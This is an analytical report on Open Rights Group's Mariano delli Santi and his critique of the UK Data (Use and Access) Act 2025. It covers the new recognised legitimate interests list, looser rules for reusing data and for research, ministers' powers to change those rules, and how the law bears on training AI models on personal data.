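# Mariano delli Santi on recognised legitimate interests, research exemptions and AI training in UK data law

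## Delli Santi, Open Rights Group and the data rules in dispute

Mariano delli Santi is the Legal and Policy Officer of Open Rights Group (ORG), a British organisation that has campaigned for privacy and free speech online since 2005. He opposed much of the reform of UK data protection law that led to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUA Act). The Act changes when organisations may use personal data and when they may reuse it for a new purpose. Delli Santi complains that they can now do both with fewer checks. He objects to a new list of purposes that organisations no longer have to weigh against people's rights, to looser rules for research and reuse, and to companies training commercial AI on personal data without consent.

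Delli Santi has a law degree from the University of Milan and a master's in IT law from the University of Tartu in Estonia, according to a speaker profile, Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Mariano delli Santi*. Before joining ORG he was legal counsel for several tech start-ups and data protection officer of the political party Volt Europa, according to GRC World Forums, a conference organiser. The staff page, Open Rights Group's *Mariano delli Santi*, still listed him in the same post in August 2026. It describes his work as litigation and advocacy on data protection, artificial intelligence and the divergence of UK rules from the EU's, and says he also exposes privacy violations by the online advertising industry. Although he criticises the government, he has also been a member of the group that advised it on inclusion and privacy in One Login, its digital identity service.

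### The rules before the reform

The main statute is the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from the EU after Brexit. Under it, an organisation needs a "lawful basis" for anything it does with personal data, including storing it. There used to be six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and "legitimate interests". The DUA Act added a seventh, "recognised legitimate interest". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains it in *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?*

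For example, a social network's contract with its users covers showing their posts to their followers, because that is the service they signed up for. If a court orders the network to hand over a post, it has a legal obligation to do so. For most other uses of the posts, it realistically has to either ask the users for consent or rely on legitimate interests.

The legitimate interests basis in Article 6(1)(f) lets an organisation process personal data without consent if it passes a three-part test, according to *The Data Shift* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin. Suppose the network wants to scan posts for scams.

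1. **Purpose.** The network has to identify the interest it is pursuing, and the interest has to be legitimate. Keeping fraudsters away from its users easily qualifies.
2. **Necessity.** The scan has to be necessary for that purpose. If the network could catch the same accounts from how fast they post, then reading everybody's private messages fails here.
3. **Balancing.** The network has to weigh its interest against the effect on the users. Would they expect the scan? What happens to somebody whom it wrongly flags? Are some of them children? If their interests or rights override the network's, it cannot proceed on this basis.

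Most of the argument over the new list concerns the third step, the balancing test, because it is the only step where the effect on users can rule out a purpose that is both legitimate and necessary. The test's obvious weakness is that the organisation applies it itself, and outsiders will rarely see the result unless somebody complains or the regulator asks.

Users who dislike the scan can object under Article 21. The network must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override theirs. In *Data Use and Access Bill*, a November 2024 briefing for the House of Lords, delli Santi calls this a poor substitute for a right to refuse, since the organisation can override the objection for reasons of its own. The criticism is fair, but he overstates the burden on individuals when he writes that they must prove that their right prevails. They have to give reasons from their own situation,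 but the organisation must demonstrate the compelling grounds.

A second rule governs what happens to data later on. Under "purpose limitation", in Article 5(1)(b), an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) used to set out how to judge compatibility, and the reform has moved its five factors, more or less intact, to a new Article 8A. Imagine that the network wants to sell posts to a car insurer, which will use them to set premiums:

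- The link between the old purpose and the new one is close to nil. People were chatting with friends.
- The context is no better, since the users have no relationship with the insurer through the network.
- Posts often reveal health, religion or politics, and the law gives such "special category" data extra protection.
- The consequences could include a higher premium or a refusal of cover.
- Safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) are no use, because the insurer needs to know who wrote what.

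The sale fails the compatibility test, but using the same posts to suggest accounts that a user might like to follow would probably pass. An organisation could skip the test if it obtained fresh consent, or if a law authorised the new use for an important public objective such as preventing crime. Even if the new use passes, the network still needs a lawful basis for it, as the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now states "for the avoidance of doubt".

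Delli Santi's case for keeping both tests is mostly about trust. He argues that people give data to a bank or a doctor for a reason, and that they will become warier of doing so if they suspect it will be passed on.

Article 5(1)(b) already treated reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, so if the network gave posts to a university team studying how rumours spread, nobody had to work through the five factors. The researchers did have to follow the safeguards in Article 89, which meant using no more data than the work required and pseudonymising it where they could. Section 19 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also prohibited research likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. It prohibited using research to make decisions about particular individuals, except in approved medical research.

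The university team, which had obtained the posts from the network, also did not have to inform every user if that would take disproportionate effort. The network had no such exemption for its own research because it had collected the posts directly from users.

The articles of the UK GDPR did not define "scientific research". Under Recital 159, a passage in the preamble that helps with interpretation, the term was already to be interpreted broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Open Rights Group (2021) thought this clear enough and argued that plain-English guidance from the ICO would help researchers more than a new statutory definition. The old rules therefore covered commercial research to some extent, and the later dispute is about how much further the new ones go.

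### From consultation to Act

The reform began under the Conservatives. On 10 September 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published a consultation, "Data: a new direction". Its proposals included an exhaustive list of interests that would be exempt from the balancing test, a statutory definition of scientific research, clearer rules on reuse, and a separate lawful basis for research. The DUA Act does not include the separate basis for research. The only lawful basis it adds is for "recognised legitimate interests", the purposes on the list. In its unsigned response of 19 November 2021, ORG answered "strongly disagree" to the definition and retitled the chapter on legitimate interests "exposing individuals to harm and discrimination".

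The government presented the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) in July 2022 and paused it in September. By October, Open Rights Group (2022) had published an analysis arguing that clause 5 conflicted with the principle of lawfulness and clause 6 with purpose limitation. These two criticisms have changed little since. Rishi Sunak's administration later withdrew the bill. A "No. 2" bill, which the law firm Mills & Reeve described as in many respects identical, followed in March 2023. It reached the House of Lords on 6 December 2023 and fell with the 2024 general election (EM Law, 2024).

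Labour announced a successor in its first King's Speech and introduced it in the Lords on 23 October 2024 as the Data (Use and Access) Bill, or DUA Bill. Kowalski (2024), in *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, wondered whether it would be "third time lucky". The official justification had shifted slightly. UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) stated the aim of reducing burdens on organisations while keeping standards high. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024) instead described "targeted reforms" to address a lack of clarity that was impeding the safe development of some new technologies.

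The wording of the provisions changed less than the justification for them. The Act's definition of scientific research and its rule on consent to research are identical, apart from paragraph numbers, to those in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, as amended in Grand Committee. Goodwin calls the Act the "final iteration" of the No. 2 bill. That is formally wrong, since Labour started afresh, but it is about right for these provisions.

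The DUA Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025 and has taken effect in stages, which the government sets out in its commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*:

- **19 June 2025.** Ministers' powers to make regulations took effect at once. They include the power to add purposes to the list of recognised legitimate interests, which therefore came into force more than seven months before the list did.
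- **20 August 2025.** A first batch of mostly technical provisions followed, along with new statutory objectives for the ICO.
- **5 February 2026.** Most of the data protection changes took effect, including all those that matter here: the list, the reuse rules and the research provisions.
- **19 June 2026.** Organisations came under a duty to handle complaints from the people whose data they hold.

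The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) confirms the February date and adds that some changes to the regulator's governance will come later.

*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) preserves the old rules for some matters that began before 5 February, such as access requests an organisation had already received and certain automated decisions it had already taken. It does not preserve the old rules on lawful bases, reuse or research, so a social network seems able to apply the new rules to posts its users wrote years ago.

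### What ORG welcomed

ORG objected less to the DUA Bill than to its predecessor. In his November 2024 briefing, Delli Santi calls the bill "a step in the right direction" and lists the provisions Labour had dropped, two of which matter more than the rest.

One is the definition of personal data. Clause 1 of the DPDI Bill would have confined the law to cases where the organisation could itself identify the person by reasonable means at the time, or where it knew, or ought to have known, that somebody else was likely to obtain the data and be able to identify the person. "Reasonable means" depended on the time, effort, cost and technology involved. If the social network had stripped the names from its posts and could no longer tell who wrote them without unreasonable effort, it could have argued that they were no longer personal data. If that argument had succeeded, none of the rules above,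 from lawful basis to research safeguards, would have applied to the posts, and disputes about the balancing test would have mattered less.

The other is the threshold for refusing requests. People can make requests to an organisation about their data, such as asking for a copy, and it may refuse if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Clause 9 of the DPDI Bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive". Delli Santi thought the new wording would make refusal easier and leave people less able to challenge late or incomplete answers.

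He also welcomed the loss of provisions that would have:

- widened the use of personal data for "democratic engagement", meaning political campaigning;
- removed various accountability duties;
- let the Secretary of State set strategic priorities for the regulator;
- made people contact an organisation before complaining formally to the regulator;
- abolished the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

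Open Rights Group's *Briefing*, a later version for the House of Commons, repeats this list and asks MPs to drop or change the same data protection clauses that delli Santi had raised with the Lords.

### Where to find the disputed provisions

In the briefing, ORG urged peers to drop clause 77, on what organisations must tell people, and Schedules 4 and 5, which list recognised legitimate interests and compatible purposes. It also asked them to reject clauses 70, 71 and 85 unless the government could justify the powers they gave ministers. ORG did not ask peers to remove or reject clauses 67 and 68, which define scientific research and loosen consent for it, although it had opposed a statutory definition since 2021. No clause corresponds to delli Santi's argument about commercial AI training, because it concerns the older legitimate interests basis, to which he wanted to add a prohibition.

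Provision numbers changed as both bills went through Parliament. The DUA Bill gained a new section 81, on children's data, which pushed the later provisions up by one. Clause 85 of the bill, on research safeguards, is now section 86 of the Act, and section 85 covers transfers of data abroad. The DPDI Bill's clause on vexatious requests is number 8 in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, as reintroduced in the Commons, and number 9 in the Lords print. The DPDI numbers below come from the Lords print.

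| Disputed change | DPDI Bill | DUA Bill, as introduced | DUA Act | Place in the UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of scientific research | Clause 2 | Clause 67 | Section 67 | Article 4(2)–(3) |
| Consent to an area of research | Clause 3 | Clause 68 | Section 68 | Article 4(6)–(7) |
| Recognised legitimate interests, and the minister's power to add to them | Clause 5, Schedule 1 | Clause 70, Schedule 4 | Section 70, Schedule 4 | Article 6(1)(ea) and 6(5)–(10), Annex 1 |
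| Reuse that counts as compatible, and the minister's power to add to it | Clause 6, Schedule 2 | Clause 71, Schedule 5 | Section 71, Schedule 5 | Article 8A, Annex 2 |
| Exemptions from telling people about research uses | Clause 11 | Clause 77 | Section 77 | Articles 13(5)–(7) and 14(5)–(7) |
| Research safeguards, and the minister's power to make further rules on them | Clause 26 | Clause 85 | Section 86 | Articles 84A–84D |

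## The list of recognised legitimate interests

The new lawful basis depends on Annex 1 to the UK GDPR, which comes from Schedule 4 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. An organisation may use personal data without consent and without a balancing test if the use is necessary for one of five purposes:

- answering a request for data from somebody who states that they need it for a public task or official function with a basis in law;
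- safeguarding national security, protecting public security, or defence;
- responding to an emergency, which means roughly an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens the UK's security;
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime, or apprehending and prosecuting offenders;
- safeguarding a vulnerable person, which means anybody under 18, or an adult who the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect needs care and support, faces neglect or harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs.

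The last two cover more than their names suggest. The government confirms in the official notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that "crime" includes fraud and money laundering, so much routine checking by banks and insurers qualifies. Safeguarding can mean protecting a type of person rather than a specific individual, so a social network could presumably rely on it to scan all its teenage users' posts for signs of grooming.

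The list mainly helps companies and charities that hold data, including data the state wants. Public authorities cannot rely on it for their own tasks. The police have separate rules for law enforcement and do not need a UK GDPR lawful basis for it, according to *Crime condition*, part of the ICO's final guidance.

### Balancing goes, necessity stays

The ICO says the main benefit of the new basis is that an organisation does not have to balance people's rights against its own interest, "because the law has already done so". The organisation must still show that using the data is necessary, which means more than just useful but not absolutely essential. The use must also be a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the purpose, with no reasonable and less intrusive alternative.

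The necessity requirement is a real constraint, but it differs from balancing. Suppose the social network can catch scammers only by reading everybody's private messages, so the scan is necessary. Under ordinary legitimate interests, the network would have to ask whether catching a few scammers justifies reading millions of private conversations, and the answer might well be no. The crime condition has no separate step for that question. The ICO's use of the word "proportionate" gives it some room to object in extreme cases, but the word does not appear in Annex 1.

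The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* sets out several other duties that still apply. Organisations must tell people which lawful basis and which of the five purposes they rely on, unless an exemption applies. They must assess the risks in writing if the use is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Using health data or other special category data needs a further justification under Article 9, and using data about offences, including suspected ones, needs one under Article 10. The Article 10 requirement will rarely stop anybody, because the ICO expects a use that meets the crime condition to satisfy it as well.

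People can also object, as they can under ordinary legitimate interests, and the organisation must then weigh its interests against theirs. The ICO warns that to carry on, an organisation needs a stronger reason than simply restating its recognised legitimate interest. But people can only object to a use they know about, and exemptions for crime and national security can remove the duty to tell them. If the network has already sent their posts to the police, objecting to the network can't prevent that disclosure.

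### "Quasi-unconditional" data sharing

In *DUA Bill*, his written evidence to the House of Commons committee, Delli Santi (2025) objects to the combined effect of three changes. Schedule 4 removes the balancing test for security, crime, safeguarding and requests from public authorities. Schedule 5 removes the compatibility test for much the same purposes, so an organisation can reuse data for them regardless of why people originally provided it. Clause 81 of the bill removed the duty on police forces to record why they were consulting a police database. He argues that together these changes authorise "quasi-unconditional data sharing" and make it harder to trace what the police do with the data.

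As an example of the danger, he cites the Metropolitan Police's admission that it had investigated more than 100 staff over inappropriate access to information about Sarah Everard, whom a serving officer murdered in 2021. In *The Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for MPs, delli Santi (2025) also worries that people may avoid digital identity services if they suspect that their details will end up with the Home Office for immigration control or with the Department for Work and Pensions for a fraud check.

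The point about balancing goes back to *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2022), where Open Rights Group argued that using data for a listed purpose would be legitimate "regardless of the impact" on people's rights and freedoms or their reasonable expectations. This is close to right as a description of the lawful basis, but it goes too far as a description of the whole law, given the duties that remain.

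Delli Santi's account of the compatibility test needs more correction. National security and defence are not in Schedule 5 because section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 already exempted them from purpose limitation. That Act also had exemptions for crime and tax, which the reform moved to the new list. The old exemptions applied only where complying with purpose limitation would be likely to prejudice the investigation or the tax collection, whereas the new conditions generally require only that the processing be necessary. The reform therefore loosened the law, but the old law was already less strict than he implies.

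He also leaves out a limit on reusing data that people originally gave by consent. Under Article 8A, in section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation can reuse such data for a listed purpose only if it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain their consent. This would protect some users of an identity service, though the Home Office would no doubt argue that no organisation can reasonably be expected to ask a suspect for consent.

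The logging change is also limited. Police systems no longer have to record why somebody consulted a file, but they must still record when and, as far as possible, who it was. Those details catch a snooping officer, who is unlikely to enter an honest reason. Still, a recorded reason gives a supervisor something to check, and without one it is harder to tell months later whether a search was legitimate.

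### Requests from public bodies

His phrase best fits the first purpose on the list, responding to a request from a public body. The organisation must share no more than the request covers, but it does not need to know whether the data is actually necessary for the public task. The ICO's *Public task disclosure response condition* allows it to rely on the requester's declaration. For the other four purposes, the organisation has to satisfy itself that using the data is necessary.

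The ICO gives the example of a public authority that asks a company whether an employee was at work on certain days. The company may send the clocking-in records for those days, but not for the whole year or for other staff. The company does not have to ask why the authority wants to know or what will happen to the employee.

The requester does not have to identify its task or the law behind it. Shoosmiths' *Response to ICO on recognised legitimate interest* (2025), a law firm's reply to the consultation on the draft guidance, called this apparently contradictory because the requester must declare that it has a task laid down in law but need not say which. The final guidance keeps this position, but it recommends that requests be in writing and specify the data, and it tells organisations to check anything whose authenticity they doubt.

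There are two good replies to delli Santi on this point. First, the requester needs its own lawful basis, which includes showing that the data is necessary for its task, so the necessity test has moved to the requester, which knows what its task requires. Second, the organisation can refuse without giving a reason. The ICO admits that refusing may be hard where the requester is more powerful, and has written separate guidance for requesters.

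But neither reply does much for the person concerned. The company has little to gain by refusing, and the authority is judging its own need. Some authorities also have legal powers to demand data, subject to any safeguards attached to those powers. The ICO's *Consultation on our draft recognised legitimate interest guidance* explains that the ICO changed its wording after the consultation so that these authorities would not assume they always had to use their powers, when they can sometimes simply ask for the data.

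### The case for the list

Safeguarding best illustrates the case for the list. A volunteer at a youth club suspects that a child is being neglected and wonders whether to tell the council. Under ordinary legitimate interests, the club should first weigh the child's need for protection against the privacy of everybody involved, and record that it has done so. The answer will almost always be to share, and the test then delays help for the child and makes a nervous volunteer more likely to do nothing. It seems better for Parliament to settle the question once than for thousands of clubs, schools and shops to settle it separately, with varying competence.

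The ICO accepts this reasoning. It describes the listed purposes as activities in the public interest, so that any potential impact on people is justified, subject to the rest of the law. It says the aim of the new basis is "greater confidence". Safeguarding was also the most common listed purpose among the organisations that answered its consultation, narrowly ahead of crime. But the consultation drew only 57 responses, 40 from organisations and seven from private individuals, so it is better evidence of what data holders want than of what the public wants.

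The argument is weaker for crime, because the old balancing test was light. Before the reform, the ICO had already told organisations in *When can we rely on legitimate interests* that their test could be brief when they were preventing fraud or reporting possible criminal acts. Removing the test saves very little in such easy cases, but it matters in hard cases, where a longer test might have gone against the organisation. In *Navigating the new ‘recognised legitimate interest’ lawful basis of public task disclosure*, Critchley and Erskine-Fox, solicitors who advise the organisations meant to benefit, call the new basis "potentially underwhelming in its limited remit".

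### Ministers' power to extend the lists

Section 70 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows the Secretary of State to vary the five purposes on the list, or add new ones, by regulations. Section 71 gives a similar power over the list of compatible reuses. These are Henry VIII powers, meaning a minister can use them to change primary legislation without a new Act.

Delli Santi's first complaint is that Parliament will not provide a real check. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but he cites the Hansard Society to point out that the Commons has not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. Open Rights Group said in 2022 that Parliament had voted down only 17 statutory instruments in 65 years, and none while legislating for Brexit and Covid-19. Governments with a majority seldom lose votes on bills either, so the figures partly reflect party discipline. But MPs can only approve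 or reject regulations, not amend them as they can a bill.

He also fears that ministers will use the powers to get round the courts. He says the previous government defended the powers as a way to step in when it disagreed with how judges interpreted the law. Parliament can properly overrule judges by passing new Acts, but he objects to a minister doing it alone, perhaps to escape a judicial review that the government is losing. This is a serious point, although the courts can quash regulations that exceed the minister's powers, which they cannot do to an Act.

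Two of his scenarios concern outright abuse. In one, a governing party changes the rules on voters' data a few months before an election. This is plausible, because the DPDI Bill would have loosened the rules for political campaigning. In the other, a "rogue" government uses regulations to legalise a mass seizure of official data like the one by the US agency DOGE. The power over the list of recognised legitimate interests would be of little use for this, because public authorities cannot rely on the list for their own tasks. The power over reuse is more dangerous, because regulations under it can single out a particular organisation or kind of data and could declare the seizure compatible with the data's original purpose.

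The Act does not let ministers delete any of the original five purposes. Before changing the list, they must have regard to people's rights and to the specific protection that children merit. They may add a purpose only if they consider it necessary to safeguard one of the public objectives in Article 23(1)(c) to (j) of the UK GDPR, such as public security, public health or an important economic interest of the UK. By ORG's 2022 account, the original DPDI Bill required ministers only to have regard to people's rights, so Labour's version is tighter.

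There are still gaps. The public-objective test applies when regulations "add a case", so a minister who stretched an existing purpose could claim to be varying it rather than adding a new one. The power over the reuse list carries no explicit duty to consider people's rights. And the Act borrows the objectives from Article 23 but not its requirement that restrictions on rights be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. As a fallback, delli Santi proposed to MPs that they add that kind of test, so that a court could strike down regulations that failed it. This seems the best of his suggestions, because ministers would keep the power but judges would have something firmer to review than the minister's own opinion.

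Delli Santi preferred to remove the provisions, and asked MPs to retable five amendments by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Three would have removed Schedule 4, Schedule 5 and the change to police logging, and two would have removed the powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Clement-Jones had told the Lords that the absence of any balancing test was crucial, and noted that the Constitution Committee had questioned the power to add purposes. None of the five amendments succeeded, so the schedules, the powers and the logging change are all in the Act.

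### What the list offers an AI developer

None of the five purposes covers a company that wants to train a general-purpose chatbot on public social media posts. The chatbot may help somebody detect a crime, but that does not make training it necessary for detecting crime. The company has to rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which still requires the balancing test.

The list might matter to a similar project if a government department wanted to train its own model and asked the social network for the posts. If the department states that it needs them for a public task laid down in law, the network seems able to hand them over under the first purpose, without weighing the effect on its users. The department would still need a lawful basis for the training. For the reuse rule, it would also have to state that the data was necessary to safeguard one of the Article 23 objectives.

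A firm that trains a fraud detector is much better placed. In an example from the ICO, an insurer can rely on the crime condition to look for signs of fraud in new claims and refer suspicious ones to its investigators. That example covers running a detector, but not necessarily training one. The ICO's *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI*, also from before the reform, treats development and deployment as distinct purposes that may need different lawful bases.

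An insurer that trains a fraud detector on its own past claims, for its own use, can probably show that the training is necessary for preventing crime. It would have to explain why synthetic data or a smaller sample would not be enough. If it succeeds, the crime condition in Schedule 5 also lets it reuse the old claims without a compatibility test. A software company that trains a detector to sell to insurers has a harder case. Annex 1 does not require the organisation using the data to be the one preventing the crime, but training becomes harder to justify as necessary the further it is from any actual fraud.

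The insurer no longer has to consider, before it starts, what happens to honest customers whom the detector flags. There can be many of them. In his briefing for MPs, delli Santi cites a Guardian report that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for possible fraud and error. The department is a public authority and could not use the list for this work, but a private detector can make the same kind of mistake. If the insurer takes seriously its duty to assess high risks in writing, it may catch the problem.

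To add AI training to the list, ministers would have to present it as necessary to safeguard a public objective. The obvious candidate is "an important economic or financial interest" of the UK. A government that regards AI as central to growth could credibly argue this, and the test is what the minister "considers" necessary. But the examples that follow those words in Article 23 are monetary, budgetary and taxation matters, public health and social security, which are mostly concerns of the state rather than of one industry seeking profit. It would also be hard to argue that safeguarding the economy requires removing the balancing test when companies can already train models under ordinary legitimate interests.

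A blanket exemption for commercial AI training could therefore be challenged in court and might well fail, but a narrow one, such as for training systems that detect disease or benefit fraud, would probably survive. Developers would still need an Article 9 condition to use health data or other special category data. Delli Santi does not predict such an addition to the list, and his argument about AI training concerns the ordinary legitimate interests basis.

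### The warning about EU adequacy

Delli Santi's last argument against the powers is that they were a major threat to the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK, which were due for review in 2025. These decisions let personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK because the European Commission has found that UK law protects the data well enough. A House of Lords inquiry and the European Parliament had both heard the same concern from people in the EU. He said losing adequacy would cost £1 billion to £1.6 billion, with at least £10,000 for each small business, based on a 2020 estimate by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank.

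The Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decisions in December 2025, six months after the DUA Act became law, and they now run until December 2031. If the warning was that the UK would lose its adequacy status at the review because of the Act, it was wrong. However, when the Commission made its assessment, the list had not yet taken effect and ministers had not used their power to extend it. The ICO's final guidance of March 2026 still contained only the original five purposes.

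His two examples of how ministers might lose adequacy were poorly chosen, because both concern other powers in the bill. One was authorising transfers to a country that the EU does not consider adequate, and the other was narrowing the definition of special category data. The second is also impossible under the Act, because ministers can remove only categories they have added themselves, as the official notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explain.

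He also argued that the powers were unnecessary if ministers would never use them, and a danger to adequacy if they would. He overlooks the possibility that ministers could make a modest addition to the list that the EU would not object to.

The renewal does not settle the part of Delli Santi's warning that concerns the courts. He told MPs that the bill would make possible a challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which does not have to agree with the Commission. The court struck down the Commission's decisions on data transfers to the United States in 2015 and 2020, both times after an Irish court referred a case to it. The UK decisions are open to the same kind of challenge, and a broad addition to either list would give a claimant much stronger grounds than the present five purposes do.

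## Scientific research and the reuse of personal data

The list of recognised legitimate interests is little help to a company that wants to train a general-purpose chatbot, but the research provisions could help more. Section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", regardless of who pays for it or whether it is a commercial activity. This includes technological development that can reasonably be described as scientific.

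The definition is nearly circular, since it explains neither what research is nor what makes it scientific. Almost everything depends on the word "reasonably", which at least makes the test objective. Even if a company sincerely believes that its engineers are doing science, a court can find that description unreasonable.

Oddly, only public health studies have to be in the public interest to count as scientific research. A firm therefore has to show a public interest if it analyses posts to track obesity, but not if it analyses the same posts to make its chatbot more fluent.

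### What the label allows

Consent normally has to be for a specific purpose. Under section 68, researchers can instead ask people to consent to an area of research, such as the study of online language, if:

- they cannot fully identify the purposes at the time;
- asking for this kind of consent fits the recognised ethical standards of the field;
- people can agree to only part of the research, so far as its purposes allow.

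This is of little use to a social network that already holds the posts, because it would still have to ask everybody.

The rule on reuse is more helpful. If the network reuses posts for scientific research and follows the safeguards in the new Article 84B, the law treats the new purpose as compatible with the old one. This was largely the position before the reform, but the Act adds an exception that was not in the old Article 5(1)(b). An organisation that collected the data by consent cannot use the research route. The ICO's *How do the RAS provisions affect the principles and grounds for processing?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on research, archiving and statistics ("RAS"), explains that people who agreed to one thing did not make an informed choice about another. The result is still a little perverse, because a network that asked for permission at the start is worse off than one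 that relied on its contract with users.

The main change, in section 77, is that an organisation that collected data directly from people no longer has to tell them before reusing it for research if telling them is impossible or "would involve a disproportionate effort". Whether the effort is disproportionate depends on, among other things, the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The exemption applies only if the organisation intends to reuse the data solely for research, archiving or statistics.

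Researchers also keep some older privileges. They can store personal data indefinitely if they use it only for research, and they can refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the work. The ICO's *What are the exemptions for research?* (2026) gives the example of a patient who drops out of a drug trial.

### "Under the guise" of research

Open Rights Group (ORG) attacked the definition most directly in its May 2023 evidence on the No. 2 bill, arguing that including commercial activity would allow companies to exploit personal data "under the guise" of research. It added that the public expects research to be ethical and to benefit society, so broadening the term would lose genuine researchers the trust they depend on. It quoted a warning from the National Data Guardian, a watchdog for health and care data, that a lack of transparency had caused important health projects to stall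 or fail.

The government replies that the definition restates Recital 159 and that the safeguards remain. This is mostly right, but UEA Law School points out that the definition is legally binding, unlike the recital. The recital's "privately funded" is also narrower than "commercial", since a charity can fund a university study without anyone seeking a profit. Still, drug companies were already treating their trials as scientific research. In 2021, ORG itself called the old position clear enough, which makes it harder to present the new wording as a radical change.

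The argument about trust applies better to the notice exemption than to the broad definition of research. The National Data Guardian warned about people not knowing what happened to their data, and a broad definition does not by itself leave anyone uninformed.

Open Rights Group (ORG) made two criticisms of that exemption in its 2022 analysis. It correctly said that the exemption would extend to data collected directly from people, which earlier ICO guidance had specifically ruled out. But ORG was wrong to describe the three factors for judging disproportionate effort as a new definition, because the same guidance listed all three and they come from Recital 62 of the GDPR.

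The reform applies existing factors, such as the number of people and the age of the data, to a new situation. These are sensible considerations when a university has received a dataset from somebody else and has no contact details, but they are much weaker excuses for not contacting people when a company can message every user through its own app.

Delli Santi's signed papers repeat little of this. Neither his November 2024 briefing for the Lords nor his February 2025 requests to MPs include the attack on the definition. Both papers oppose the notice clause, but most of the argument under that heading concerns the next clause, on requests for copies of data. Delli Santi fears that AI developers will build systems that are hard to search and then claim that searching them would be unreasonable. He does not discuss how the notice clause would affect research.

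Delli Santi objects in both papers to ministers' power to "add or remove safeguards" for research by regulations. In its 2022 analysis, ORG went further, warning that a minister could scrap the bans on research likely to cause substantial damage or distress and on research used for decisions about particular people. Article 84D, in section 86 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, prevents ministers from removing either ban or the requirement for measures to minimise the data used.

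Ministers can, however, change the meaning of "approved medical research", which is the only exception to the ban on decisions about particular people. At present, a recognised ethics body has to approve such research. A minister could try to accept approval from a company's own ethics board, which would make the exception much wider. This gap is worth closing, but it is much smaller than delli Santi's wording suggests.

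### The public-interest amendment

In January 2025 the Lords voted for a different remedy, an amendment by the crossbencher Viscount Colville of Culross that would have required scientific research to be in the public interest. The government opposed it, and the Commons removed it in committee that March. The Act therefore applies the public-interest condition only to public health studies.

Ministers had relied on the word "reasonably". According to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), the Lords minister gave some reassurance, in a letter to peers of 27 November 2024, that research would still have to pass a reasonableness test. The speaker still worried that the new definition might have unintended consequences for copyright law, which has its own exception for data mining by researchers. That worry seems misplaced, because the definition applies only to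 references in the UK GDPR.

The reassurance does not really address Colville's point. A reasonableness test can exclude work that is not science, but it would still allow science that benefits only the company doing it.

The amendment probably wouldn't have stopped much if the ICO had interpreted "public interest" as it does elsewhere. Research on health data and other special category data already has to be in the public interest if it relies on the research condition in Article 9. The ICO's draft accepts any clear public benefit for this purpose, including "more efficient or effective products and services for the public". Most AI developers could claim that. The amendment would still have made them state the benefit and defend it, but it would also have made things somewhat harder for researchers whose work has no obvious use yet.

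### Ten million users' posts

Suppose the social network has ten million users and reuses their posts to develop a language model. It collected the posts on the basis of its contract with users, not their consent, and it calls the project research.

It first has to show that the description is reasonable. The ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026), a draft published in February, proposes four criteria:

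- The work aims at a meaningful improvement in science or technology that benefits the whole field.
- It follows a planned, documented and ethical method that an expert would recognise as scientific.
- The outcome is uncertain, even to experts.
- It produces knowledge that others could use, although the company does not have to publish it.

An experiment on whether a new training method needs less data could meet all four. A project to build an ordinary chatbot from a published recipe would be unlikely to, because the draft counts copying or tweaking existing technology as evidence against research, along with having no uncertainty except whether customers will buy the product. Much AI development falls between these cases, and the same team may run genuine experiments and later train the commercial model.

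The ICO is fairly generous to companies in borderline cases. In its example, a firm that sells identity checks investigates why its facial recognition is less accurate for some groups, then uses the results to improve its algorithm. The ICO accepts this as scientific research. The network could make much the same argument for investigating why a model misinterprets regional slang.

The criteria are also less strict than they appear. The ICO uses "should" for all four, which the front page of its draft, *The Research, Archiving and Statistics Provisions* (2026), explains means expected good practice. A company can depart from them if it can show that it complies with the law in another way. In its consultation from 27 February to 5 May, the ICO (2026) particularly asked for views on the criteria and the notice exemption. It published the final guidance, *The research, archiving and statistics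 provisions* (2026), on 18 November.

A research project passes the compatibility test automatically if the network meets the conditions in Articles 84B and 84C. The network must be unable to fulfil its research purpose without processing the personal data. The ICO's *What requirements and safeguards must we have in place?* (2026), also a draft, describes such processing as "essential", which is stricter than the ICO's usual account of necessity. The network has to use anonymised posts if they would do. If one million users' posts would answer the question, it is hard to see how it could justify using ten million.

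The weakness here is that the network chooses its own research question. Studying how language models learn grammar does not require details of anyone's private life, but studying how a model's handling of British online conversation improves with scale requires something very like the network's own database. A regulator could object that the network had chosen the question to fit the data, but it would need to know a lot about the project to prove it.

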